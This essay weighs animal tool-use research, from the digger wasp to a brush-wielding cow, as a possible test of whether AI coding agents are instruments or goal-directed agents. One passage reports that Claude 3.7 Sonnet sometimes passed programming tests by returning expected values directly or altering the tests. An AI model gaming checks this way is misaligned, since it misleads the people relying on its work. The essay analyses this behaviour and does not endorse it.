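# Animal tool-use tests as criteria for agency in AI systems

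## The question and the background it needs

Comparative psychologists run experiments to find out whether an animal using a tool is fitting it to the problem in front of it or running through a fixed routine. A fixed routine is a sequence of acts that some cue sets off and that the animal carries through whether or not it still works. Researchers can build versions of these experiments for machine-learning systems. The question is whether the results could mark the point where such a system stops being an instrument and becomes a goal-directed agent. We can fully explain an instrument's behaviour by what its user or designer makes it do, without referring to any goal of its own. An agent selects its actions for the outcomes they bring, and changes them when those outcomes or their causes change.

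A crow can bend a piece of wire to lift food out of an apparatus, and a coding model can write a script to read a file it cannot otherwise open. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a software-repair system that wrote its own program to analyse files in MARC, the format in which libraries exchange catalogue records, because simple shell commands could not easily do the job. Scripts like this are now common. In the evaluation reported in *CUAWright* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one script or similar file in 89 of its desktop computer tasks (84.8%). For one task, it wrote a script that joined all the image files into a single picture so that it could look for medical records in one go.

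An action is goal-directed if it depends on both what the actor expects it to cause and whether the actor wants that result. The crow may have bent the wire because it wanted the food and expected a hook to lift it, or because it had a habit of bending pliable things that happened to work. The script has at least three possible explanations. The model may have written it to get the file's contents. Its training text may include many programmers writing parsers for odd file formats, which would make a parser the likely next thing to write. Or the designers may have asked for it, and in this case they partly did, since *Live-SWE-agent* encourages its model to create tools that speed up the work.

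Neither success alone nor counts of tools can distinguish between these. Only 192 of the 776 files in the *CUAWright* evaluation (24.7%) appeared in two or more separate commands, but a script that runs once may have done exactly what the task needed. The informative cases are those where something changes, such as when the food or the file loses its value or the tool stops working.

### Tool AI and agent AI

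People who worry about advanced AI have argued since the early 2010s over a related distinction, between "tool" and "agent" AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of AI far beyond human ability, partly for ignoring this distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

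Karnofsky explained the difference between a tool and an agent by comparing two programs. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences of A and the other actions that scored well, whereas the agent executes A. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculating from the executing, so they can choose to build the tool. He thought the tool was far safer because nothing in it gives the program a reason to mislead anybody.

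On this account the distinction lies in the last step of the program, which a programmer can inspect. Karnofsky also conceded that one could fit a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how strongly a system prefers them) to the actions of Google Maps, as to any set of actions. Anyone judging from behaviour therefore needs more than a goal that fits what a system did, since one always exists. A test has to create a situation in which a goal predicts different behaviour from the rival explanations.

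The best-known reply is the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that tool AIs will not stay tools. One reason is economic. If a human reviewer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, improving the algorithm can't make the whole process more than twice as fast, and the better the algorithm gets, the more there is to gain by removing the reviewer. The other reason is that a system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. An agent can also always imitate a tool by declining to act, so it should never do worse than a tool, given enough data to learn when acting is useless.

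The market for AI agents supports the economic half of Gwern's argument. The half about learning needs careful reading because Gwern defines action broadly enough to include a neural network giving more weight to some parts of its input than to others. That kind of selection can improve a system without giving it anything that would count as a goal in an animal experiment. Gwern's argument therefore predicts more systems that execute actions, but not how many of them are agents in the stricter sense. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI has to look like a single goal-directed mind, and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services.

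Today the difference between Karnofsky's tool and his agent can be a setting. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user by default to approve each action, which comes close to his tool version. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by their 750th session users did so in more than 40%. Switching it on does not change the underlying model, so it neither gives the model goals nor removes any it has.

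How people should oversee an AI system depends on whether it is an instrument or an agent. They can stop an instrument from deleting files by changing the instruction or removing the delete function. An agent that wanted the files gone would look for another way, such as overwriting them, so its overseers would have to protect the files as well as restrict that function. The effect on responsibility is less clear, because a company that deploys an agent has still chosen to deploy it, but the user's request would explain less of what happened. Users are often unsure of their own role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study in which some participants misunderstood when a human had to take over.

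Human supervision also decreases as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's data, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, so for now most mistakes can be corrected.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation, one small piece (a token) at a time. It cannot open a file by itself. It gets that ability from a harness, the ordinary software around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

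The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available functions, the current folder and the user's request. The model then generates either a message to the user or a tool call, which is text that makes the harness run a function. After running the function, the harness adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model generates a message with no tool call. For the MARC file, the model might use one call to try to print the file, get gibberish, write a parser with a second call and run it with a third.

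In Codex, the model retains nothing between rounds. Each request includes the full history, and when the history nears the limit of what the model can process, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Any persistence the system shows over an hour of work therefore depends on records that the harness stores and sends back.

This makes the subject of a test less obvious for an AI system than for a crow. Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" for the same thing, which queries the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) applies "agent" to the model, then lists four components that together produce the behaviour: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. A tester who changes the harness may get a different result from the same model.

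The meaning of a result depends just as much on how the model was trained. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Much of that text records people pursuing goals, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early model trained only to predict, could imitate agents. Pretraining therefore raises the possibility that a model's response is only what its training text predicts for that input, which is called the extrapolation explanation.

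Developers then add reward training. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Outcomes now help shape what the model does, but this does not mean that the finished model acts to bring them about. Similarly, a rat that has pressed a lever a thousand times for food may keep pressing out of habit rather than to get food.

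*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the stronger view that AIs become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its evidence includes Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or by altering the tests. A goal of passing the tests would explain this behaviour, but so equally well would a habit of taking shortcuts that training happened to reward, and the report doesn't show which explanation is right.

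The same doubt applies to more welcome behaviour. Claude stops to check in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This might suggest that it keeps track of whether it is about to get the wrong result, but Anthropic also builds ambiguous situations into training and rewards the model for pausing in them.

AI companies' definitions of an agent do not settle this. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes simple chatbots and programs that only classify text. Anthropic's April 2026 definition is a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" rather than following a fixed script. In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic said there was no agreed definition and counted any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent.

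A "fixed script" here means that a programmer's code sets the order of the steps in advance, which is different from the psychologists' fixed routine. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls systems that work this way workflows and contrasts them with agents. A model could choose the order of every step itself and still do so by rote.

### What a behavioural threshold would have to do

The proposal to evaluate artificial agents by their tool use is more than twenty years old. In *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents*, St. Amant and Wood (2005) recommended the methods of animal research to computer scientists for two reasons in particular. Animal researchers are wary of wishful thinking and design experiments to rule out simpler explanations. They also test animals repeatedly on one apparatus, changing it slightly each time to see when the animal fails.

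St. Amant and Wood sketched a "tooling test" in stages, each meant to give evidence of more intelligence than the one before:

- simple tool use, such as poking an object with a pole to bring it within reach;
- tool construction, such as slipping a length of pipe over a wrench handle to get more leverage (the wire-bending crow is among their examples);
- use of tools whose workings are partly hidden, such as picking a lock;
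- collaboration, in which the subject sees what a partner is trying to do and supplies the help that is missing.

Research on animals suggests slightly different grades. Tool use means using one object to change, or learn about, another, with the user responsible for how the tool is applied. Tool making means changing an object so that it works, or works better, as a tool. Metatool use means using one tool to get or make another. A model that calls a search function may be using a tool, and one that writes a parser may be making one. A model that runs an installer to fetch a program it needs might be engaging in metatool use.

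St. Amant and Wood give reasons not to read these grades as steps towards agency. They mention wasps that use a pebble to pound down the earth of their nests, and say these wasps cannot learn. They also doubt that using a tool on raw material differs conceptually from using a tool to make another tool.

Their own test measures intelligence and assumes agency. Before it starts, the tester needs some idea of what goals the subject might have, and the subject has to be willing to cooperate. Assuming agency is harmless when the subject is a hungry monkey, but a language model's agency is what is in dispute. Machines can also be built to pass the easiest stage. *Effective Tool Use in a Habile Agent* (2005) describes giving a Sony Aibo robot dog the ability to pick up a stick and use it to reach objects beyond its range.

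A behavioural threshold for agency would have to classify systems as instruments or agents from what they do, with known error rates, and not just rank their performances. A user of the test needs to know both the share of instruments that pass and the share of agents that fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a test passes 90% of agents and 10% of instruments, and that 10 of every 100 systems tested are agents. Then 9 agents and 9 instruments pass, so a system that passes is equally likely to be either. The threshold would also have to specify the harness and the tools, since the test measures the system in combination with them.

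Researchers have proposed parts of such a threshold but have not agreed on a complete one. St. Amant and Wood supply a sequence of tasks, but they wanted graded results and set no cut-off. Lassiter and Bent collect metrics under five headings (environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time), but they also draw no single line between agents and everything else. Some of these metrics measure skill alone. The Tool Dexterity Index, for example, adds one point for the best use of a tool, subtracts one for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. A lookup table that matched every problem to the right tool would therefore get full marks.

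Estimating error rates is even harder, because it requires systems whose status everyone already accepts. A pocket calculator is clearly an instrument, but no artificial system is uncontroversially an agent. One way around this problem is to assess something other than behaviour. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the orchestration code that runs an agent, which takes fewer resources and is less risky than running the agent on tasks. The code can show which functions a model may call and when a person has to approve, but finding out whether the model would stop calling a function once the result had become worthless requires running the system.

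## What counts as tool use, in animals and in software

To run an animal tool-use experiment on software, a tester first has to decide which of the software's acts count as tool use. Engineers call the functions that a language model can request "tools", but that doesn't establish that requesting one is tool use in the sense applied to animals. Comparative psychologists have been revising their own definition since the 1960s, usually because someone found a case it misclassified, and several of those cases have close counterparts in software.

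### The definitions from Hall to Shumaker

In 1963 Hall defined tool use as an animal's use of an object, or of another living organism, to gain an advantage. The object had to be separate from the animal's body and to extend the animal's movements or make them more efficient. In 1971 Jane van Lawick-Goodall (now better known as Jane Goodall) described tool use as using an external object as an extension of the mouth, beak, hand or claw to reach an immediate goal. Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, point out that "immediate" is hard to apply, because chimpanzees sometimes prepare their termite-fishing tools and walk half a mile before using them.

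Alcock's 1972 definition refers to an effect rather than a goal. Under it, an animal uses a tool when it handles an inanimate object that its own body did not produce, and doing so makes it more efficient at changing the position or form of a separate object.

In 1980 Benjamin Beck published the version that became standard, and in 2011 he revised it with Shumaker and Walkup. The 2011 definition has five conditions:

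- The tool is external to the user.
- It is unattached to its surroundings, or attached but still manipulable. (Beck's 1980 version allowed only unattached objects.)
- The user employs it to change the form, position or condition of a target more efficiently. The target can be an object, another organism or the user itself.
- The user holds and directly manipulates it, either during use or beforehand.
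- The user is responsible for orienting it properly and effectively.

In all these definitions, a user affects a target by means of a tool. A capuchin monkey hanging from a pole by its tail doesn't count as using a tool, however skilfully it handles the pole, because the pole isn't acting on a target. Nest building doesn't count either because, as van Lawick-Goodall pointed out, the bird works directly on the nest with its beak or claw. The definitions agree on little beyond this. Dani and Ramsey cite a 2013 comparison by Crain and colleagues, who found no single criterion that all the leading definitions shared.

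Lever pressing shows why Beck and his colleagues wanted the conditions on handling. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food fits Hall's definition because it uses an external object to gain an advantage. Beck excluded it because the lever is fixed to the box and the rat does not carry it. The 2011 definition allows some attached objects, so it must presumably exclude lever pressing through its conditions on holding and orienting. The rat pushes the lever, but whoever built the box determined which way the lever moves and what it does.

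Hunting with a rifle fails the same conditions. Shumaker, Walkup and Beck count hunting with a spear or a bow as tool use, but they classify the rifle as a construction, their term for linked objects that nobody manipulates as a whole once they are finished. The shooter never handles the bullet and is not responsible for every connection between rifle, bullet and animal. This puts rifle hunting in the same category as nest building. Dani and Ramsey object that rifle hunting is closer to hunting with a spear, which seems right.

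### Information, grip and release

Two observations published in 2005 prompted a further revision. A wild gorilla used a stick to test the depth of the water it was wading through, and some dolphins wore sponges on their snouts while they probed the sea floor for food. Most researchers call both of these tool use, but the gorilla's stick doesn't change the water in any way that matters. In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, St. Amant and Horton therefore defined tool use as control over a freely manipulable external object with one of two goals. The user aims either to change the physical properties of a target through a "dynamic mechanical interaction", such as striking or levering, or to affect the flow of information between itself and its surroundings, including other organisms.

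The revised definition replaces Beck's "unattached" with "freely manipulable" to include cases such as a bird using a hook that hangs on a string from the rim of a tube. The bird swings the hook until it catches the handle of a small bucket, then pulls up the food. Beck's definition excludes this because the string is tied to the rim, although it includes a bird that does the same with a loose hook. The revised definition also requires a dynamic interaction. This excludes a chimpanzee that puts on a hat and thereby changes its own "condition" to that of wearing a hat, as well as one that stacks boxes to reach fruit, which Beck had counted as tool use.

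In 2018, Fragaszy and Mangalam proposed replacing tool use with a narrower concept, tooling. An animal is tooling when it deliberately grasps an object, so that body and object form one system, and uses that system to produce a mechanical effect where the object meets a target. The object adds at least one new way of moving, and the animal has to reorganise its other movements around it. A person holding a screwdriver can turn a screw, but has to keep their fingers around the handle and the shaft in line with the screw.

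Fragaszy and Mangalam defined tooling so that researchers could measure every part of it. They complained that reports of animal tool use provoke curiosity but rarely advance any theory, because the category isn't tied to a particular mechanism. The drawback of their precision is that tooling excludes objects an animal lets go of, such as thrown branches and dropped stones.

Dani and Ramsey keep the broad category and divide it both by whether the user holds on to the tool and by whether the tool works through contact or information.

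| | Mechanical effect | Informational effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool kept** | A crow extracts prey from a crevice with a twig (tooling belongs here) | A gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick |
| **Tool released** | A vulture throws a stone at an egg | A ground squirrel throws material to draw a predator away from its burrow |

They expect generalisations to hold better within one of these cells than across tool use as a whole.

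### A search, a calculator, a script and an email

In *What Are Tools Anyway?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried to connect language models' tool calls to the animal literature. They define a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, and say the model uses it by generating the function call and its inputs. They quote the 2011 definition of animal tool use only as far as the effect on another object, leaving out the conditions that the user hold the tool and orient it. Without those conditions, it is much harder to exclude the rat's lever.

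The table below applies all the conditions to four calls, assuming that the model alone is the tool user. The third call runs a script that the model wrote to rename some files.

| | Web search | Calculator | Running a script | Sending an email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **External** | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the model wrote the script | Yes |
| **Changes a target** | No, it brings back information | Only the model's own prompt | Yes, the files | Yes, the recipient's inbox |
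| **Held and manipulated** | No | No | No | No |
| **What the model can orient** | The query | The numbers and the operation | The whole script | The address and the wording |

The condition that a tool be external applies well to AI models, because software outside the model runs every tool call. A model that multiplies two numbers by generating the digits itself has not used a tool, just as an animal digging with its claws has not. A script that the model wrote is harder to classify because the model produced it. Alcock would have excluded an object that an animal produced from its own body, whereas the 2011 definition includes even faeces.

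The four calls differ on the condition about changing a target. Renaming files changes a target in the ordinary sense, if a file counts as an object. A web search, like the gorilla's stick, qualifies only under St. Amant and Horton's clause about information. Shumaker, Walkup and Beck considered stating that an organism's "condition" could include its sensory input or knowledge, but they left this out.

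The calculator fits worst, since it neither alters anything in the environment nor provides information about it. *Human uniqueness in using tools and artifacts* (Heersmink, 2022) has a category that would suit it better, cognitive artifacts, which are objects such as abacuses and maps that help someone perform a cognitive task. Wang and colleagues likewise give computation its own category of software tool, alongside perception and action. Perception and action roughly match Dani and Ramsey's informational and mechanical columns, but computation has no matching column.

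None of the four calls meets the requirement that the user hold the tool. The model is idle while the script runs and cannot adjust to feedback the way a crow does when it works a twig into a crevice. It is more like a vulture that has already thrown its stone. If the model is the user, all four calls belong in the "released" row of Dani and Ramsey's table, and none of them is tooling.

In software, orienting a tool becomes choosing the arguments that will make the function do what the task needs. The amount of choice varies widely. One function that Wang and colleagues mention returns the current time and takes no arguments, so calling it is much like pressing a lever. When a model writes a script, it has to choose nearly everything.

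Training complicates the question of who is responsible for directing the tool. According to *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact formats of its standard tools, which include a command line and a text editor. A rat's lever press also results from many rewarded attempts. But the condition concerns who directs the tool on a given occasion, so a carpenter who has driven thousands of nails is still responsible for where the hammer lands.

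Of the animal and human cases, the rifle comes closest to a tool call. The model issues the call, much as a shooter pulls a trigger, and a chain of software that the model never handles carries it out. Anyone who agrees with Dani and Ramsey about the rifle therefore has a reason to count tool calls as tool use, at least when the model has a real choice of arguments.

### Where the user ends

Everything in the table depends on treating the model as the tool user, but engineers often draw the boundary elsewhere. *Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the popular formula that an agent is a model plus a harness, and counts everything except the model, including the tools, as harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, observes that people use "harness" both for a layer of software around the model and for a whole product such as Claude Code.

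If the user is the model plus its harness, the condition on handling seems easier to meet, because the harness sends the search request itself and can stop a script that runs for too long. But the functions built into the harness are no longer external to the user. A file-editing function becomes something like a hand, and editing a file with it involves only the user and the file, like a bird placing a twig in its nest. A script saved on the disk is a separate object, so running it can still count as tool use.

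If the tool user is the whole product, more of the tools become part of the user. Anthropic offers web search and code execution that run on its own servers, and a customer who asks a question may see only the finished answer. The interpreter that ran the code is then part of the tool user, and using it resembles mental arithmetic. Sending an email is different because the message has to reach someone outside the product. The person typing the question is also a tool user, and their tool is the entire product.

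The same event can therefore be tool use, the use of a body part, or something closer to thought, and examining the event more closely will not settle which it is. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) favours a wide boundary, on the grounds that agency emerges from the coupling of the model with the environment that organises its activity. A wide boundary may best explain why a system performs well, but in a test of goals it credits the combined system with choices that a programmer made. For example, if a fixed rule makes the harness search the web before every answer, the model plus harness counts as having chosen to search, even though the model had no part in the choice.

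Wang and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model itself to generate the call. An earlier definition they quote, from Mialon and colleagues, also allowed a rule to trigger it. A tester who prefers the wider boundary can avoid the same problem by recording which component made each choice. Neither approach settles how many tool users there are when one model serves many conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats this as a main difficulty in telling one language-model mind from another.

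### Can tool use show that there is a user?

Inferring that a system has goals from its tool use is circular if the definition of tool use already includes a goal. St. Amant and Horton give a pair of cases in which whether an animal counts as using a tool depends entirely on its goal. A wasp pounds the ground with a pebble, and a chimpanzee pounds the ground with a nut that fails to open. In both cases the object is unchanged and the ground is flatter. Only the wasp has used a tool, because it was flattening the earth around its nest, while the chimpanzee was trying to open the nut.

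The same ambiguity arises when a coding model runs a program that writes a log. The program is the tool if the purpose was to get the log, but the target if the purpose was to find out whether the program works. An observer therefore has to attribute a purpose before applying the definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from ordinary ones, describes a similar order, in which people generally have to identify an agent before they can ascribe planning or deliberation to it.

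Alcock's definition avoids the circularity because it refers only to effects. But "user" then means only whatever moves the tool. An insect following a fixed routine can qualify, as can an industrial robot with a welding torch if the definition extends to machines. Because the definition doesn't mention goals, meeting it doesn't support the conclusion that the user has one.

St. Amant and Horton anticipated a related complaint, that observers have to infer goals because they cannot see them. They answered that people applying Beck's definition were already inferring goals, because it describes animals doing one thing in order to achieve another. That is a fair defence of a definition meant for cataloguing behaviour. If a vulture drops a stone that just misses an egg, a biologist can reasonably record an attempt to break the egg. But it would be a mistake to cite that record later as evidence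 that the vulture had a goal. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as whether the vulture keeps throwing stones at eggs it has learned are empty.

Wang and colleagues suggest another way to connect tool use to agency, using Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. By this definition, a model that only calls a calculator is arguably not an agent, while one that searches the web can be. The definition concerns whether information or effects pass between the system and its surroundings. It is not circular, but a model could search the web on every request, whether or not the results were useful, and still qualify.

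### Can a tool be an agent?

Under the animal definitions, a tool can have goals of its own. For example, when another macaque charges, a macaque will sometimes grab an infant and hold it, which prevents or softens the attack. Under the 2011 definition the infant is a tool, specifically a shield, but it still has whatever goals young monkeys have. People who call AI "just a tool" often mean that it has no goals of its own, but that does not follow from its being a tool under these definitions.

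Some accounts exclude living tools. Alcock's definition requires an inanimate object, and Heersmink leaves the use of other organisms out of his account of animal artifacts. These exclusions apply to a living sponge as much as to a monkey, so they don't depend on whether the organism has goals. The word "tool" describes a thing's role in another's action, whereas calling a system an instrument is a claim about what explains the system's own behaviour, which needs separate evidence.

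The infant is arguably a poor comparison for an AI system, because the adult uses it as an object and its own actions hardly matter, whereas people use AI systems for what they do. Wang and colleagues include a closer case, in which one language model calls another as a tool, say to translate a passage. The translating model meets their definition of a tool, and if its developer has given it a dictionary function, it can use a tool itself while the first model is using it. The same system can therefore be both a tool and a user of tools, at least in their sense of "user". So the fact that a company sells a system as a tool, and that customers use it as one, does not settle whether it is also an agent.

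### What tool users have in common

Tool use may reveal little about the user's mind, even when nobody disputes who the user is. Woodpecker finches on the Galápagos Islands use twigs and cactus spines to get insects and similar prey out of holes in trees. Some individuals never do this, and neither does a close relative, the small tree finch. Teschke, Cartmill and colleagues compared these birds in *Sometimes tool use is not the key* (2011) to test whether tool users are better at physical problems.

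In one task, two hooked canes lay under a transparent lid, each with a piece of food next to it. Only one piece was inside the hook, so only one cane would bring food when the bird pulled it. In the other, the bird perched on one of two levers to tilt a platform, and had to choose the side where the food would roll out without falling into a hole. Six birds from each group tried each task, and the table shows how many learned it.

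| | Cane task | Seesaw task |
|---|---|---|
| **Woodpecker finches that use tools** | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **Woodpecker finches that do not** | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| **Small tree finches** | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The cane task resembles what woodpecker finches do in the wild, so it should have favoured the tool users. They did not do significantly better than the woodpecker finches that did not use tools, and the small tree finches made the fewest errors on both tasks. With six birds in a group, this cannot show that experience with tools makes no difference. An advantage of five birds to three would be large if it held up in a bigger sample, and Teschke and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed subtle effects. The results are clearer evidence against the idea that the tool-using species understands physical problems better in general.

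Eight of 18 woodpecker finches opened a box with a hinged lid, while none of eight small tree finches did. Four of the successful birds used tools and four did not. Teschke and colleagues attribute the success to how often woodpecker finches touched the box. Three of them also stabbed repeatedly at the lid with sticks or pieces of wire, which never worked. St. Amant and Horton's definition counts failed attempts as tool use, so these birds were using tools even though the tools could not open the box.

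A follow-up with crows had a different result. In *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?* (2013), Teschke, Wascher and colleagues gave the cane task to New Caledonian crows, which make elaborate tools in the wild, and to carrion and hooded crows, which do not habitually use tools. Five of the eight New Caledonian crows learned it, but none of the seven other crows did. This fits the idea that sophisticated tool use goes with better physical reasoning. However, most of the New Caledonian crows were caught in the wild, while the carrion crows were raised by hand. It is also strange that the large-brained carrion and hooded crows did worse than small tree finches. The New Caledonian crows were not significantly better than the woodpecker finches, whose tools are much simpler.

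Comparisons between other species agree with the finch results. *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot* cites an experiment in which vervet monkeys, which do not regularly use tools in the wild, did better than chimpanzees at getting food across a table with a trap in it.

The absence of tool use is no more informative than its presence. *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* (Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin, 2025) reports the first documented tool use in Sunda crows, which used a hooked stick to extract food from closed containers at Singapore Zoo. The paper suggests that the necessary abilities may be common to the crow family, and that whether a species uses tools depends on what its environment demands. A language model depends on its environment more strictly, because it cannot make a working tool call unless its developer has supplied functions. The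 number of tool calls a system makes is therefore partly a measure of what its harness offers.

A definition of tool use is more useful for designing a test than for interpreting one. If the model is defined as the user, a search function as the tool and the model's answer as the target, the tester knows to keep the harness constant and change the search function, perhaps by making it return pages about the wrong subject. The definition doesn't predict whether the model will stop calling the altered function.

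## Telling flexible tool use from a fixed routine

Experimenters can test whether an animal is following a fixed routine by interrupting it. They undo or block one step partway through a sequence of acts and watch what the animal does next. If it carries on with the remaining steps, it is not monitoring their results. If it goes back and repeats part of the sequence, it has registered that something is wrong. If it repairs the damage and continues from there, it has responded to the specific problem. This interruption test works on any sequence of acts, with or without a tool, and the best-known case involves a wasp and a cricket.

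### The digger wasp

Wasps of the genus *Sphex* stock their burrows with paralysed insects for their young to eat. A wasp drags a cricket to the entrance, leaves it there while she goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. In the story that cognitive scientists tell, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside. The wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in again without it, and she repeats this every time the experimenter moves the cricket, on one occasion forty times. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp in his work for about 30 years.

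*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces this version to a 1963 book on the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Wooldridge seems to have taken it from a 1931 biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. That book describes the forty repeats and, in the same paragraph, a second experiment in which the wasp stopped repeating herself. Wooldridge left out the second experiment.

The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879. He also tested another colony of the same species, and those wasps began to drag the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. Fabre treated them as exceptions, which suited his view that insects act from fixed instinct. Other researchers later repeated the test, some with related wasps that hunt caterpillars or grasshoppers.

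| Researchers | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900** | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | Changed after about four rounds on two days and seven on another |
| **Baerends, 1941** | *Ammophila campestris* | Up to 20 repeats before changing |
| **Teschner, 1959** | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| **Brockmann, 1985** | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated to the end of the test, 10 changed, 9 did not finish |

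Jane Brockmann's study was the most systematic. She moved each wasp's prey to 15 different places in random order, up to 8 cm from the entrance, and then put it back where the wasp had left it. The wasps always pulled it in from there, so moving the prey caused the repeats. Since she stopped at 15, nobody knows how long the 12 wasps still repeating the routine would have continued. She retested 14 wasps, of which four kept repeating the routine and five broke out of it.

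The wasp's repeated visit to her nest may serve a purpose. Walter Teschner saw that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so they would have to learn to turn at the entrance in order to skip it. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again stops the prey from getting stuck in the nest. Prey also slides away from the entrance on sandy slopes without an experimenter moving it. One of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar down a slope six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, held it above the opening, braked it with her legs while she turned, and drew it in.

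Even the wasp that repeats herself forty times is less rigid than the story suggests. When she comes out and the cricket is gone, she looks for it and brings it back. If she were only following a fixed sequence of steps, she would try to pull in a cricket that was no longer there. She does, however, fail to skip a visit she has already made. An interruption test should therefore record what the subject did after each interruption and how many rounds it took to change, since "passed" or "failed" would hide most of this. It also needs many subjects and some knowledge of what each step is for.

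Keijzer offers two hypotheses about why people kept telling the story without the contrary results. One is that the story suits both people who think human minds are fundamentally different from mechanisms and people who think human minds are mechanisms too. The other is that people automatically sort things into agents and non-agents, and the wasp stops seeming like an agent once the experimenter controls her completely. He cites an experiment in which moving displays stopped seeming alive when viewers could start them at will. If he is right, there is some reason to distrust the impression that a coding model is "just a machine" because it has run the same failing command ten times.

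### Signs of flexibility

Researchers also look for flexibility in undisturbed behaviour. The usual signs are that the animal chooses a suitable tool, stops using it when it is not needed, changes its technique to fit the task, and uses it in new settings. These signs are weak evidence of flexibility unless the change in behaviour suits the problem. The woodpecker finches, for example, were using tools in a new setting when they stabbed at the box lid, but the stabbing was useless.

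Some insects show several of these signs. *Aphaenogaster* ants drop debris into liquid food and carry the soaked pieces back to the nest. An Oxford University Press blog post (2018) describes how these ants choose among materials, tend to improve some of them, and learn to use unfamiliar ones more effectively. The review *Object use in insects* (2024) found that object use is not widespread among insects but occurs in a diverse range of them, and that some use objects flexibly. A small brain is therefore not enough reason to assume that an insect's tool use is a fixed routine.

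In January 2026, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg published a study of Veronika, a pet cow in Austria who scratches herself with sticks. They repeatedly laid a deck brush in front of her in a random orientation and recorded which end she used and where on her body. According to the journal publisher's press release, posted on Scimex as *Can cattle use tools?*, she typically used the bristles on broad, firm areas such as her back, with wide, forceful movements. On softer parts of her lower body, she switched to the smooth handle and moved it slowly. Because the brush's orientation was random, a cow that always grabbed the nearer end would not have shown this pattern.

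Smithsonian magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* reports that the researchers watched 70 trials and at first thought Veronika was using the handle by mistake. They changed their minds when they saw that she used it on particular parts of her body. The wasp's return to her burrow also looked like an error until someone worked out what it was for. Veronika sometimes gripped the brush by the middle of the handle, which let her use either end by turning her head.

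This is good evidence that the cow matches the end of the brush and her movements to the part she is scratching, but weaker evidence about how she does it. She has had more than ten years to discover that bristles feel good on her back and bad on her udder, so she could have learned which end to use where without working anything out. Osuna-Mascaró doesn't know how she learned, and the evidence comes from only one cow. In Science News Explores' *This tool-using cow stunned scientists with her smarts*, Lindsay Matthews, an animal behaviour researcher who was not involved in the study, suggests trying her with other tools, such as one with a brush at both ends. Removing the bristles between trials would be closer to an interruption test. If she kept using the end that had lost its bristles on her back, she would be following its position or appearance rather than the feel of the bristles.

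### Why the origin of a behaviour does not settle the matter

People often assume that evolved behaviour is rigid. In a radio story carried by KRWG, the biologist Rob Shumaker describes the bolas spider, which throws a sticky ball of silk at passing insects and reels them in. He says all the available information indicates that the spider's genetic history completely controls this behaviour. The story also attributes antlions' throwing of sand at their prey to genetic programming.

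That may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but evolution can produce a routine that depends on feedback. Gerard Baerends found one in the same caterpillar-hunting wasps that he had made repeat a sequence up to 20 times. These wasps keep several nests going at once and check each one before bringing more food. Baerends gave them plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted how much they brought according to what they had found on a single visit, and the effect could last into the next day. So the same species was rigid about pulling in a caterpillar but flexible about how many to fetch. Testing whether the spider is flexible would take a similar experiment, such as removing its ball of silk to see whether it makes another before it tries to throw.

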